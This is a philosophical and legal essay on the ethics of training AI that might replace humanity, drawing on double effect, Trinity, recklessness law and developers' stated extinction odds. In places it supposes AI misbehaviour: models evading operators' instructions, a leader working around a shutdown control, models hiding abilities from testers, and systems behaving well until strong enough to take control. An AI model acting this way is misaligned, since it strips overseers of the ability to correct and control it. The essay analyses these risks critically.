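*Intention and permissibility* (Saemi 2009) explains Matthew Hanser's distinction between what people may do and whether someone acts permissibly in doing it. Someone may close a door to keep a baby warm, but he acts impermissibly if he slams it and wakes the baby. Hanser extends this distinction to reasons, holding that an agent acts permissibly only if the reasons he acts on really do justify what he does. On this view, the laboratory that aims at human replacement acts impermissibly even if people may train the system.

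Saemi objects that a man who sticks pins in a doll, believing that this will kill his enemy, would also act impermissibly, although he harms nobody. The objection has little force in the aimer's case, because her training run may actually bring about what she hopes for. The risk-taker is harder to defend on Hanser's account than under the doctrine of double effect. If he publicly gives medicines as his reason for training the system but is really doing it for his bonus, his actual reason doesn't justify the danger, so he too acts impermissibly, although he aims at no harm.

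The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood holds that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if its bad effect is intended than if the effect is only foreseen. This distinguishes the laboratories in close cases. Suppose the expected medicines only just justify a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The risk-taker may proceed, but the aimer may not, because her intention strengthens the reason against her act. At one in ten, the benefits probably justify neither of them. The regulator could therefore stop the aimer and allow the risk-taker only when the benefits barely justify the risk, and nobody can measure a catastrophic risk from AI precisely enough to identify those cases.

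The legal philosopher Victor Tadros bases much of his case on the idea that it is wrong to harm people as a means to one's own goals. That idea applies to an aimer whose machines have to use people, but, like Quinn's explanation, it fits less well if she only wants them out of the way.

Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, argues against all views on which a bad aim makes an act worse for its victims. She says the victims cannot point to anything affecting them as a reason against the act, and a member of the public would be in equal danger from either laboratory. McMahan answers with a case in which an innocent man is about to be murdered. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may stand aside. You then notice that the murderer might damage the man's organs, which could save several patients. It seems clearly wrong to shoot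 the man in the head yourself, though he would die at the same time either way and so be no worse off. If the difference between killing and letting die can matter without leaving the victim worse off, perhaps the difference between aiming and foreseeing can too. This will persuade only readers who already think that killing is worse than letting die, but Kamm and Thomson do think so in many cases.

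Lillehammer's own counterexample is a man who truthfully tells a woman's friends that she entered a talent contest and was eliminated in the first round. He does it purely to humiliate her. Lillehammer argues that the cruelty is part of the act itself, and that we need no deeper principle to see why it is wrong. If the aimer announced that she was building people's replacements because people deserved no better, the announcement might be wrong in this way. Her training run is harder to describe that way, because it would look the same whatever she hoped.

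Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, defends the view that intentions have no direct bearing on permissibility, but he considers its best-known arguments flawed, including those that appeal to the oddness of consulting one's intentions and the impossibility of choosing them. He thinks the strongest evidence for the view is that every attempt to justify the opposite view has failed. That is modest support for a view held so confidently, and it leaves open the possibility that Wedgwood or Hanser is right.

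Even if they are right, the regulator may not be entitled to stop the aimer on that basis. McMahan imagines a commander who has rightly decided to bomb a military facility next to a hospital. One of his pilots would aim at the facility but would probably be shot down. The other is very skilled but would drop the bombs only to kill the children in the hospital and spread terror. McMahan thinks the skilled pilot would act wrongly but that the commander may still send him. He argues that people are responsible mainly for their own intentions, and that preventing others' wrongdoing matters little compared with preventing harm. He would save 101 people from accidentally falling off a cliff rather than 100 others from being pushed.

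By this reasoning, a regulator who could license only one laboratory should choose the aimer's if it were slightly safer. But McMahan assumes in the cliff case that the murderers will be locked up afterwards and will harm nobody else, whereas the aimer would go on running her laboratory.

### Identical only at the start

Michael Bratman devised his version of the two bombers more to study what intentions do than to settle a moral question. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his remark that one can accept the distinction between intending and expecting without supposing it can bear "so much moral weight". His theory is useful here because it explains how an intention shapes what someone does next.

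On Bratman's account, an intention gives a person problems to solve, rules out plans that conflict with it, and guides what she does as circumstances change. The terror bomber has to work out when the school will be full and which bombs will destroy it. He cannot order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, since this would defeat his purpose. If the children moved, he would have to look for them. The tactical bomber has no such problems and can order the troop movement.

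Because the aimer intends machines to replace people, she must find a way for them to take over from people who can switch them off. The risk-taker does not have this problem. Suppose the regulator offers both laboratories a reliable shutdown control that is free, would not slow their work, and is operated by an independent body. The risk-taker can gladly accept it, because his plan does not depend on its absence. If the aimer's plan requires people to lose control, she cannot accept it permanently. She may install it to get her licence, but she will have a reason to find a way round it.

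The two leaders would also respond differently to the same events. If a model began evading its operators' instructions, the risk-taker would have a reason to halt the run, while the aimer would have a reason to find out what caused the evasion and preserve it. If an accident then turned the public against general-purpose systems, the risk-taker could still look for medicines with narrower programs built for biology. The aimer would have to keep pursuing general-purpose systems or give up her goal, because narrow programs cannot replace humanity.

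Moschella gives a related reason to expect her to persist. Drawing on the legal philosopher John Finnis, she argues that when people choose something they organise themselves around it and remain committed to it until they make a contrary choice. Merely accepting a side effect does not commit them in the same way. She presents this as a claim about the nature of choosing, not a psychological finding, so the regulator cannot use it to estimate how often people with bad aims carry them out.

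This gives intention a role that Thomson and Scanlon can accept. Scanlon says that intentions have "predictive significance" because they affect what is likely to follow from an act and can raise legitimate concern about later harms. The stipulation that the laboratories have equal odds obscures this role. If the odds covered everything that either leader would ever do, knowing the aimer's hopes would not change them. But an engineer who compares the designs can vouch at most for the current training run. The regulator also has to estimate what will happen to the safeguards next year, and what each leader wants is evidence about that.

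Other evidence can outweigh it. The risk-taker has competitors and investors, so he too has a reason to drop a safeguard when it becomes expensive. If he has asked for three exemptions in a year, while the aimer has irrevocably handed her shutdown control to outsiders, the regulator should worry more about him. Some aimers also wouldn't object to outsiders having that control, such as one who expects humanity to disappear only as a side effect and doesn't think anyone would use it to stop her machines.

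Aims are also easy to hide. If the regulator refused licences to avowed successionists, applicants would soon learn to conceal their views. The free shutdown control is a better test, because anyone who refuses a free safeguard has to explain why. A regulator could impose the control on both laboratories, watch how each leader treats it, and stop only the aimer if only she tried to weaken it. He would then be stopping her for what she did and was likely to do next, and he would treat a risk-taker who did the same in the same way.

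### Conviction and weakness

Even if the two training runs are equally permissible or equally wrong, their leaders may deserve different amounts of blame. Lillehammer explains that, for Scanlon, to judge someone blameworthy is to judge that her reasons reveal attitudes that damage her relations with others, giving them grounds to regard her differently. A neighbour would have such grounds if he learned that the aimer hoped machines would replace his children. He would also have grounds if he learned that the risk-taker was putting the children at risk for money, though he might think that attitude less hostile.

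The comparison is harder if the aimer is sincere. Suppose she has thought about succession for years, believes it would be the best thing that could happen, and takes no salary. Suppose also that the risk-taker has concluded that the danger is too great and that he ought to stop, but carries on because he likes the money and the status.

Markoč describes an old view, which he traces to Aquinas, that believing an act is wrong makes it wrong, but believing it is right does not make it right. A Nazi who thinks it is his duty to murder Jews still acts wrongly. On this view both leaders act wrongly, the risk-taker because he defies his conscience and the aimer because her conscience is mistaken. Markoč doubts that defying one's conscience always counts against a person. Huckleberry Finn believes he will go to hell for helping Jim escape from slavery, and readers admire him for helping. But Huck's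 conscience is mistaken, whereas the risk-taker's is correct if he is right about the danger.

The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have an argument that would reverse the usual ranking of the two leaders. Someone who unknowingly serves a guest poisoned soup is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing, perhaps because she ignored a warning on the tin. She is to blame for ignoring the warning only if she knew she shouldn't ignore it, or was to blame for not knowing that. The chain has to end somewhere, and they argue that it can end only in an act that the person knew was wrong when she did it. Rosen applies the same reasoning to moral ignorance. He thinks it would be unfair to blame an ancient Hittite slaveholder who grew up where nobody questioned slavery and who did nothing he believed wrong in forming his view of it.

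On this argument, the aimer's sincere conviction excuses her unless she acquired it by doing something she knew she should not do, such as deliberately avoiding people who might have changed her mind. The risk-taker has no excuse, because he knows he ought to stop and does not. Rosen and Zimmerman think blame begins with this kind of act.

Elizabeth Harman rejects this. She accepts that ignorance of fact can excuse, as it excuses the cook who had no way of knowing about the poison. But she denies that ignorance of morality does, because people who do terrible things in the belief that they are right often care too little about what matters morally, and they are to blame for that. Nomy Arpaly similarly holds that praise and blame depend on how someone responds to the features that make acts right or wrong, whether or not she judges the acts correctly. On her view, Huck deserves credit because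 he responds to Jim as a person, even though he would call what he is doing a sin.

On Harman and Arpaly's view, the aimer's sincerity does not excuse her if it rests on too little concern for the people she would displace. The risk-taker's bad conscience does not make him worse than someone who cheerfully takes the same risk for the same money. If it comes from real concern for the people he endangers, it counts slightly in his favour, though he has let a salary outweigh that concern. On their approach the aimer will often be the worse of the two, but that depends on how much people matter to her, not on whether she intends harm as such.

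The dispute is over whether it is fair to blame someone for ignoring a reason that she sincerely could not see. Rosen's case is strongest for the Hittite, who had nobody to tell him he was wrong. The aimer, however, can hardly have avoided hearing from the many people who object to being replaced. If she has listened carefully and remains convinced, Rosen would still excuse her. Many readers will find that hard to accept, since she proposes to end human control of the world without asking. Her persistence despite so many objections looks like evidence for Harman's diagnosis, that she cares too little about the people who object.

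Part of her conviction may also be factual. If she believes, on good evidence, that the machines will be conscious and happy, Rosen and Harman would both excuse a mistake about that. They would disagree about whether to excuse her further belief that the machines' happiness would entitle her to replace people with them, because that belief is moral.

The risk-taker may not be acting against his own judgment either. Many developers apparently believe they are right to build, because somebody less careful would otherwise do it. If they are wrong, their mistake may be partly factual, about what rivals would do, and partly moral, about what a person is allowed to do to forestall them. Rosen's argument could then excuse the risk-taker as readily as it excuses the aimer.

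Few people are certain whether machines should replace humanity. Suppose the aimer is 80% confident that succession would be good. By her own estimate, there is then a one in five chance that she is working towards one of the worst wrongs anyone could commit, and she goes ahead. Rosen's excuse for the Hittite, who never suspected he was doing wrong, does not cover her. She too is knowingly taking a risk, in her case that her plan is wrong, and she would have to justify taking it on behalf of everyone else.

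## The Trinity test: knowingly taking a risk with everyone's lives

Someone who aims to replace humans with AI but is only 80% sure of her cause is gambling with everyone's lives, and so is someone who knowingly risks that outcome with his product while dreading it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, faced a similar situation. The project exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Some of its physicists had earlier wondered whether such an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire.

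### Whether the air could burn

Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller, a fellow physicist on the project, raised the question in 1942. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientists, thought it serious enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, dates the meeting a year later than Bethe did. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Oppenheimer and Compton still decided to keep working on the bomb, in case Germany built one first, while finding out how great the danger was.

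Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until more nuclei fused, and so on around the planet. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they fly past nuclei. This radiation escapes the hot region because air is transparent to it.

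Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy gains and losses in a report for Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. When they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts of usable energy. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest around a hundred billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. To sustain a reaction, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to such temperatures, because fast particles would escape from a smaller ball before giving up their energy. By one recent estimate, the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about a hundred million.

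The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way they had not analysed, and said that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) presents this last sentence as a doubt that the project's leaders had not settled when they went ahead with the test. However, the report dates from August 1946, more than a year after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier study in 1943, but it is unclear how closely its reasoning matched the report's. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts then. He had a motive for saying so, since he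 was arguing that the much larger hydrogen bomb he hoped to build would be safe.

Most of Teller's colleagues seem to have stopped worrying long before the test. Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Fermi took bets at the test site on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe described this as a way of mocking Teller's fears, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first, but *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that he later decided the joke had calmed people down. Still, the chemist James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

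Trinity is therefore a poor example of people who believed there was a real chance of killing everyone and went ahead anyway. Its physicists took the possibility seriously, worked out how the fire would have to spread, and found that it would go out. Häggström compares their report with the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, in which OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed". The two reports use similar wording, but OpenAI's judgment rested on tests of what one model could do, and nobody has an argument about advanced AI comparable to the physicists' argument about nitrogen.

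Even a good argument can leave something out. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about seeking an injunction against an experiment that might end the world, gives the example of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos expected an explosion equivalent to five million tons of TNT and got fifteen million, because their model left out how one form of lithium reacts when neutrons hit it. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the navy had closed, and one of the crew died. If even one in a thousand calculations of this kind has such an omission, a calculation cannot by itself establish that a risk is one in a billion.

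### Three in a million

The figure of three in a million in many accounts of Trinity comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The physicist Adrian Kent tried to find out where the figure came from. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that the Konopinski report contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. When he asked Bethe through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had written in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities, but after the war Time reported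 that he had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely".

Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure of three in a million, because he never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. Ball is more doubtful, since many of Buck's quotations closely match passages in Compton's memoir, published three years earlier. The figure is worthless as a measure of the danger, but if Compton did give it, it is some evidence of the risk he considered tolerable in a war against the Nazis. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone comes to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

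### What makes risk-taking reckless

Assuming Compton believed his three-in-a-million estimate, he was reckless under the Model Penal Code if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so departed grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. To decide, a court would consider the nature and purpose of his conduct and the circumstances he knew about.

English law has a shorter test for recklessness, which comes from *R v G* (2003). In August 2000 two boys, aged eleven and twelve, lit some newspapers behind a shop and left them burning on the concrete under a plastic bin. They expected the fire to go out, but it spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. The trial judge had to apply an older rule, under which someone could be reckless about an obvious risk he had never considered, and the jury convicted them. The House of Lords, then the country's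 highest court, quashed the convictions and abandoned the rule. Lord Bingham held that a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

Both tests require awareness of the risk. A developer who sincerely thinks that talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense is not reckless about it, even if his belief is foolish. The heads of the leading companies cannot easily claim to believe this. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, and Häggström thinks it is untenable to claim that they are unaware of the danger. But the accused must have been aware of the risk in what he actually did. Someone who thinks that today's models are fairly safe, but fears those of 2030, may not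 be aware of a serious risk in releasing the model he has just finished. A prosecutor would have to argue that the whole programme is the dangerous act, because each model funds the next and helps to build it.

The Code also requires that the person disregard the risk. Developers can point to their safety teams and tests, but someone who takes precautions can still be reckless. In 1986 the English High Court considered the case of a martial arts student who broke a shop window while aiming a kick close to it to impress his friends. He said he had reduced the risk by planning to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres. The court held that he was reckless because he knew that some risk remained. Häggström argues that the companies' safety tests leave a great deal of risk, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model might hide its abilities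 from testers, and testers have to work with the model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. A developer who accepts these points and relies on the tests anyway resembles the student, while one who stops when the tests come out badly has a better defence against the charge of disregarding the risk.

Whether a risk is substantial depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A 1% chance of scratching someone's car is trivial, but a taxi driver who takes a 1% chance of killing his passengers to save five minutes is taking a substantial risk. Playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% chance of death. By that standard, the chances of extinction that some developers have given for AI are plainly substantial, though one in a million is harder to classify. *R v G* does not require the risk to be substantial, so an English court could go straight to whether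 taking it was reasonable.

Under the Code, a court must consider the purpose of the conduct. This is awkward for philosophers who hold that intentions cannot affect whether an act is permissible, because a jury could find a risk justified when someone takes it to search for medicines and unjustified when someone takes it hoping for the disaster. Even if the jury only asked whether each person was reckless, it could reach different verdicts on someone who aims at the disaster and someone who only risks it. Under *R v G*, whether a risk is reasonable may depend on its purpose in the same way.

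### The odds developers give

The table gives probabilities that people at leading AI companies have stated themselves. Häggström takes Amodei's range from a podcast interview, and news outlets reported the others.

| Who | When | Stated probability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | 10 to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, through the AI itself, its misuse or conflict over it |
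| Elon Musk, head of xAI | July 2026 | 10 to 20% | AI contributing to human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, researcher at Google DeepMind | 2026 | 10% or more | AI killing all humans |

Amodei's range is the oldest, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, the top of that range. The numbers are similar but measure different things. A catastrophe in Amodei's sense could leave most people alive, and only Hubinger's figure has a deadline. None of them is the probability that a particular model will cause a disaster.

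Nobody calculated these figures, so they deserve some of the suspicion that Bethe had for Compton's. They may be too high or too low by a large factor. This matters less for judging recklessness, which legally depends on how dangerous a person believes AI to be. A person's guess is evidence of that belief, even if it is poor evidence of the actual danger. A developer who privately thinks the chance is one in ten cannot defend himself by saying that no scientific method supports his estimate.

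### How small would be small enough?

Some chance of killing everyone must be acceptable, since even crossing the street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war. Häggström would not object to a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But one in a million looks different, because with eight billion people alive it means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

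He does not treat that sum as decisive. Decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, because the method can make any action forbidden or required if someone imagines a large enough disaster. The objection is much weaker at the probabilities in the table. One in ten is an ordinary probability, and a one in ten chance of killing everyone comes to 800 million expected deaths.

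When physicists were debating the safety of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, Kent defended expected deaths as a measure of risk. Some people feared that the collider might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued that the chance of this over ten years was below two in a hundred million, which they called a safe and stringent bound. With six billion people alive, the bound guaranteed only that the expected number of deaths was no more than 120. Kent pointed out that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Since people generally prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average, he argued that a risk of that size would be at least as bad, though he thought the real risk was probably zero. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd"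 to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent then compared the bound with British rules for nuclear waste. Under those rules, a yearly chance of more than one in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Hubinger's 10% within a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, or ten trillion times that limit. Kent's standard may be too strict for a technology with large benefits, as he admits when he discusses collider research, but Hubinger's estimate would exceed even a far laxer one.

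The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a much laxer limit in 2023. He suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström does not give his own number but puts it well below the present risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage.

Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it separately to every release. If each release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ. That is 50.3% for 34 releases and 49.3% for 35, so catastrophe would be more likely than not by the 35th release. Several companies together could reach 35 releases quickly. To keep the total risk across 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

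The risks from successive AI releases may not be independent. If one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control AI, determines whether any of the releases is dangerous, each safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe too, and the total risk grows more slowly. That evidence is weaker when each system is more capable than the last, because a system that cannot take over the world will look harmless whatever it is inclined to do. Either way, without an agreed limit on the total risk, every company can find its own next step tolerable.

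### Can anything justify the risk?

Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because humanity faces other dangers and AI might save it from them. This argument is harder to make at higher risks. Suppose a gamble had a 10% chance of causing extinction but would otherwise remove every other threat to humanity's survival for a century. It would improve humanity's chances of surviving the century only if those other threats together posed a risk of more than 10%. Natural threats pose far less. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. The argument therefore depends on human-made dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, which AI may also increase.

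Developers could also wait. If ten more years of safety research would reduce the chance of extinction from AI from 10% to 5%, going ahead now makes sense only if other threats add more than half a percentage point of extinction risk for each year of waiting. Some people may believe the threats are that large, and a developer who uses them to justify going ahead should be able to say so and explain why.

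A second defence is that rivals will build advanced AI anyway. Häggström separates this claim from the belief that it is better for humanity if one's own company gets there first. The claim alone is a weak excuse, just as a man who poisons a reservoir is not excused by proof that his neighbour was about to poison it. A safer company might reduce the total danger by taking part, but only if it displaces a more dangerous rival. If a rival's system has a 12% chance of causing extinction and one's own has a 10% chance, replacing the rival's system lowers the danger by two percentage points. But if both companies finish and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes extinction is nearly 21%.

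The history of the AI companies suggests that rivals tend to multiply. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and then xAI. The founders may all have been sincere, and even right about the companies they distrusted, but four companies are now racing instead of one.

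The Manhattan Project also had a rival, the German bomb programme, which the project's leaders overestimated. According to Ball, Germany never pursued a bomb with real conviction, because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, rates the German programme's political commitment as only moderate. Compton and Oppenheimer could not have known this when they met, and their fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what they knew. But Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, and the project continued with Japan as the enemy. Someone who takes a grave risk because of a rival has a duty to keep checking whether that rival is still competing.

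Ord hoped that developers of later technologies would avoid this kind of arms race, since the world was not on the brink of total war and the technologies were not weapons. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, was less hopeful when he wrote in support of a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. He wrote that American companies could probably coordinate, but that competition with China might lead to excessive risks like the one he believed the Manhattan Project had taken at Trinity. Häggström responds to the usual argument about China by saying that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American leaders to destroy the world. This is a reason to attempt an agreement, though it does not show that either side could check whether the other was keeping it.

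The most personal defence of taking the risk is that people alive today have a great deal to gain. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die eventually and a superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and would live another 1,000 if all went well. Counting only expected years of life, the gamble is better than never building superintelligence unless the chance of disaster is above 96%. That result comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,000 years, for which nobody has any evidence. The calculation also leaves out the option of building superintelligence later.

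About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if success would save all of them, a year's delay is worthwhile, counted in present lives, if it reduces the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. To reject that delay on these grounds, a developer who puts the danger at 10% would have to believe that a year of careful work could not bring it below 9.25%. They might believe this if they thought that safety research depends on having the most advanced models, or that a pause would only let less careful companies catch up. The disagreement is then about how much a delay would reduce the danger, and it may be narrow.

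This argument counts only people who are already alive. Kent estimates that if humanity lasted as long as the Earth remains habitable, about 10<sup>17</sup> more people might be born, and he would give their lives the same weight as the lives of people today. Even a tiny reduction in the risk would then justify a long delay. Häggström has come to consider future generations a distraction in this debate, because the deaths of everyone alive would be bad enough.

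### Nobody asked

Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people his products might endanger whether they accept the risk. A surgeon asks the patient before operating. In Häggström's example, a taxi driver at least asks his passengers, a man and two members of his family, whether he should try to jump a lifting bridge, and they can refuse.

Getting consent from everyone at risk is difficult. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk whom Häggström cites, argues that informed consent in medicine includes the right to opt out. Nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If each person had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, including the development of most of the technology that has made people richer. Letting a majority decide for the rest may be fair, but it is not informed consent. Häggström would settle for democratic approval, given in elections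 where voters understood the risk and the candidates argued about it. He thinks this has not happened.

Developers might answer that elected governments have heard the warnings and let the work continue. That is some kind of permission, but an undecided government has not consented on its citizens' behalf, and companies that lobby against regulation cannot fairly treat the absence of regulation as approval. Kent would have society agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and take advice from experts who have no stake in the result. When companies decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, people with a stake in the result make the decision without society's agreement.

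The risk-taker would still be in a better position than the aimer if they asked people for consent. He could describe his plan honestly and hope that people would agree, since he wants for them what many of them want for themselves. If the aimer told people that she hoped to replace them, she would expect most of them to refuse.

### Prosecuting before anything happens

Most American states have a crime that seems to fit the risk-taker. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits reckless endangerment if he recklessly does something that places, or may place, another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. People commonly face the charge for firing guns into the air or fleeing from the police with an unwilling passenger in the car. Since proving purpose also proves recklessness, the charge could apply to the aimer too, without proof that she attempted murder.

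Prosecutors have not charged a company with reckless endangerment for creating a risk of human extinction, and such a case would be hard to win. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk existed, when experts' estimates of it differ by many orders of magnitude. A developer's admission that he believes the chance is 10% would help show that he was aware of a risk, but it is weak evidence that his estimate is right. Courts are also used to dangers where similar conduct has killed people before, and no AI system has ever come close to killing everyone. A defendant could add that no law warned him that training a model was a crime. Even if the prosecution won, the offence is only a misdemeanour under the Model Penal Code.

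The best argument for prosecuting AI companies for endangerment is that the law applies before any harm occurs, while there are still courts to enforce it. The defendants' state of mind, often hard to prove, is in this case a matter of public record. A prosecutor might do better with a smaller danger than extinction, such as the release of a model that the company's own engineers had warned could help someone build a weapon. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the alleged use of ChatGPT in planning a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. That case concerns deaths that have occurred, but it shows that a prosecutor may be willing to treat an AI company as a suspect.

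However, a prosecution would fall hardest on the most candid developers. Hubinger and Nanda have stated their fears openly, while an executive with the same fears could keep quiet and later claim he saw no danger. If prosecutors used statements about risk as evidence, companies would tell their staff to stop talking about it, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about the danger.

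Civil law offers a way to hold AI developers liable without proving what they believed. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat building powerful, poorly understood AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for the harm even if he took every reasonable care. Weil explains that an ordinary negligence suit would not help, because courts judge how carefully someone did a thing and rarely whether he should have done it. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, and rarely whether he should have been driving such a large car or making the journey. It would similarly ask whether an AI company followed standard precautions, and not whether it should have built the system.

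Since no one can sue after extinction, and even a smaller disaster might bankrupt the company, Weil would also make companies pay extra damages for near misses. If an AI system running a drug trial tricked people into taking part and some of them fell ill, the court would add damages for the much worse harm such a system might have caused. This works only if near misses are common. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, the damages could cover a loss 1,000 times as large as anyone could insure, but if there were only ten, they would have little effect on the most extreme risks. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would produce no near misses for courts to penalize.

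## R v Woollin: when near-certainty counts as intention

A developer who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten is at worst reckless about it. If his estimate rises every year and he keeps building, at some point an English judge would let a jury decide that he intended the disaster, even if he dreaded it. The courts put that point at near-certainty in R v Woollin, the case of a father who killed his baby.

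Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. In the House of Lords judgment *R v Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn records that the prosecution did not claim that Woollin wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. But a killing is murder in English law if the killer intended death or really serious injury, so the jury had to decide whether Woollin could have intended a serious injury that he did not want.

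The trial judge at first told the jurors they could find intention only if Woollin had known that serious injury was virtually certain. The next morning he told them it was enough that Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter because the second instruction had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. The Court of Appeal had thought the jury would have reached the same verdict anyway. Lord Steyn was less sure, since nobody suggested that Woollin had ill-treated the child in any other way.

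### The tests before Woollin

Before *Woollin*, judges had spent nearly forty years revising when foresight counts as intention. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest killed a policeman who was clinging to his car. The House of Lords held that he was guilty of murder because he had foreseen death or serious injury as a likely result. It treated him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament abolished this reasonable-person rule in 1967. Since then, a prosecutor has had to show what the accused himself had in mind, so a developer who has never thought about catastrophe cannot intend it merely because others would have foreseen it.

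Hyam set fire to the house of a woman she saw as a rival in love, killing two of the woman's children. In 1974 the House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority each used a different test. One thought it was enough that she knew death or serious injury was highly probable, another that she knew it was probable, and the third that she realised there was a serious risk of it.

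The next case, *R v Moloney* (1985), concerned a soldier on leave who had been drinking with the stepfather he loved. They argued about who could load a shotgun faster, the soldier proved faster, and his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger. He did, and killed him. He said he had not aimed and had never thought that anyone might be hurt. The trial judge told the jury that a person intends whatever he foresees will probably happen, a definition taken from the standard textbook. The House of Lords rejected that definition and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Lord Bridge held that the probability a person foresees must be "little short of overwhelming" to establish intention, but he also suggested that juries should ask whether death was a "natural consequence" of the act.

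That phrase caused problems within a year. Two striking miners, Hancock and Shankland, pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger. The jury heard the "natural consequence" wording and convicted them of murder, but the appeal judges found the wording misleading because it left out probability. Later in 1986 the Court of Appeal dealt with Nedrick, who had poured paraffin through a front door and set it alight, killing a child. The facts closely resembled Hyam's. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, used the case to write a model instruction for juries, and the House of Lords approved it in *Woollin* with small changes.

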